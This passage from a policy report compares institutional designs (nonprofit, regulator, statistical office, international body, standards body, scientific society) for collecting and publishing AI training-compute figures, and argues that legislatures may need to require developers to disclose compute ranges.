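The public would know from the band alone that the model was above the European threshold. It would be below the American one, unless the state laws counted some operations that the EU leaves out. An outside estimate could not settle whether the model was below the American threshold, even with a "Confident" label. The researcher could use the exact total but would not learn the model's size or how much data the developer used, which are probably the details rivals want most.

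### Comparing the designs

The table compares how the designs would probably work in practice. Most are untested for compute data, so the entries are judgments based on how similar bodies operate.

| Design | Access to true figures | Independence from firms | Independence from governments | Openness | Continuity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with several funders | Only what developers disclose | Good if paid work is limited | Fair, with many funders | High | Good while grants last | Days to months |
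| Regulator's register | Strong; can demand records | Good, but needs firms' expertise | None | Low without special rules | Can end with a change of government | Weeks |
| Statistical office | Strong, through compulsory surveys | Good | Good where the law protects it | Totals and counts only | Strong | Months |
| International body | Depends on member governments | Good | Weak | Needs members' consent | Strong once established | Years to set up |
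| Industry standards body | Members have them; the body need not | Weak | Good | Open standard; figures optional | Depends on members | Fast once members agree |
| Scientific society | None | Mixed, because of industry funding | Good | High | Good | About a year |

The main trade-off is that the bodies best able to make developers report training compute often face the tightest limits on publishing it. Developers accept compulsory reporting more readily if the law protects their secrets, and a regulator that leaked those secrets would face lawsuits and less cooperation. Epoch AI can publish whatever it finds, though this is partly because no one is required to give it data.

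A regulator and a nonprofit could offset some of each other's weaknesses. If the regulator published bands for training compute, Epoch AI could correct any estimate that fell outside them. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an official band of 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 would show that this was too high. Conversely, if strong public evidence pointed to a figure well above the official band, the regulator would have a reason to inspect the developer's records again. This arrangement would need secure funding for the nonprofit and a clear legal right for the regulator to publish bands, but no new international agency.

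Developers could also publish the figures themselves, since a regulator's duty of confidentiality does not bind them. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know the compute for each model and could release it within a day. Ritchie notes that Our World in Data's chart of training compute lacks even a rough estimate for half of the models, including almost all the leading ones from the past year. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. If progress depends mostly on compute, it will be limited by how fast companies can build chip factories and power plants. Companies have had years to volunteer the numbers, so a legislature that wants them will probably have to require each developer to publish at least a range for a model's training compute when it releases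 the model.
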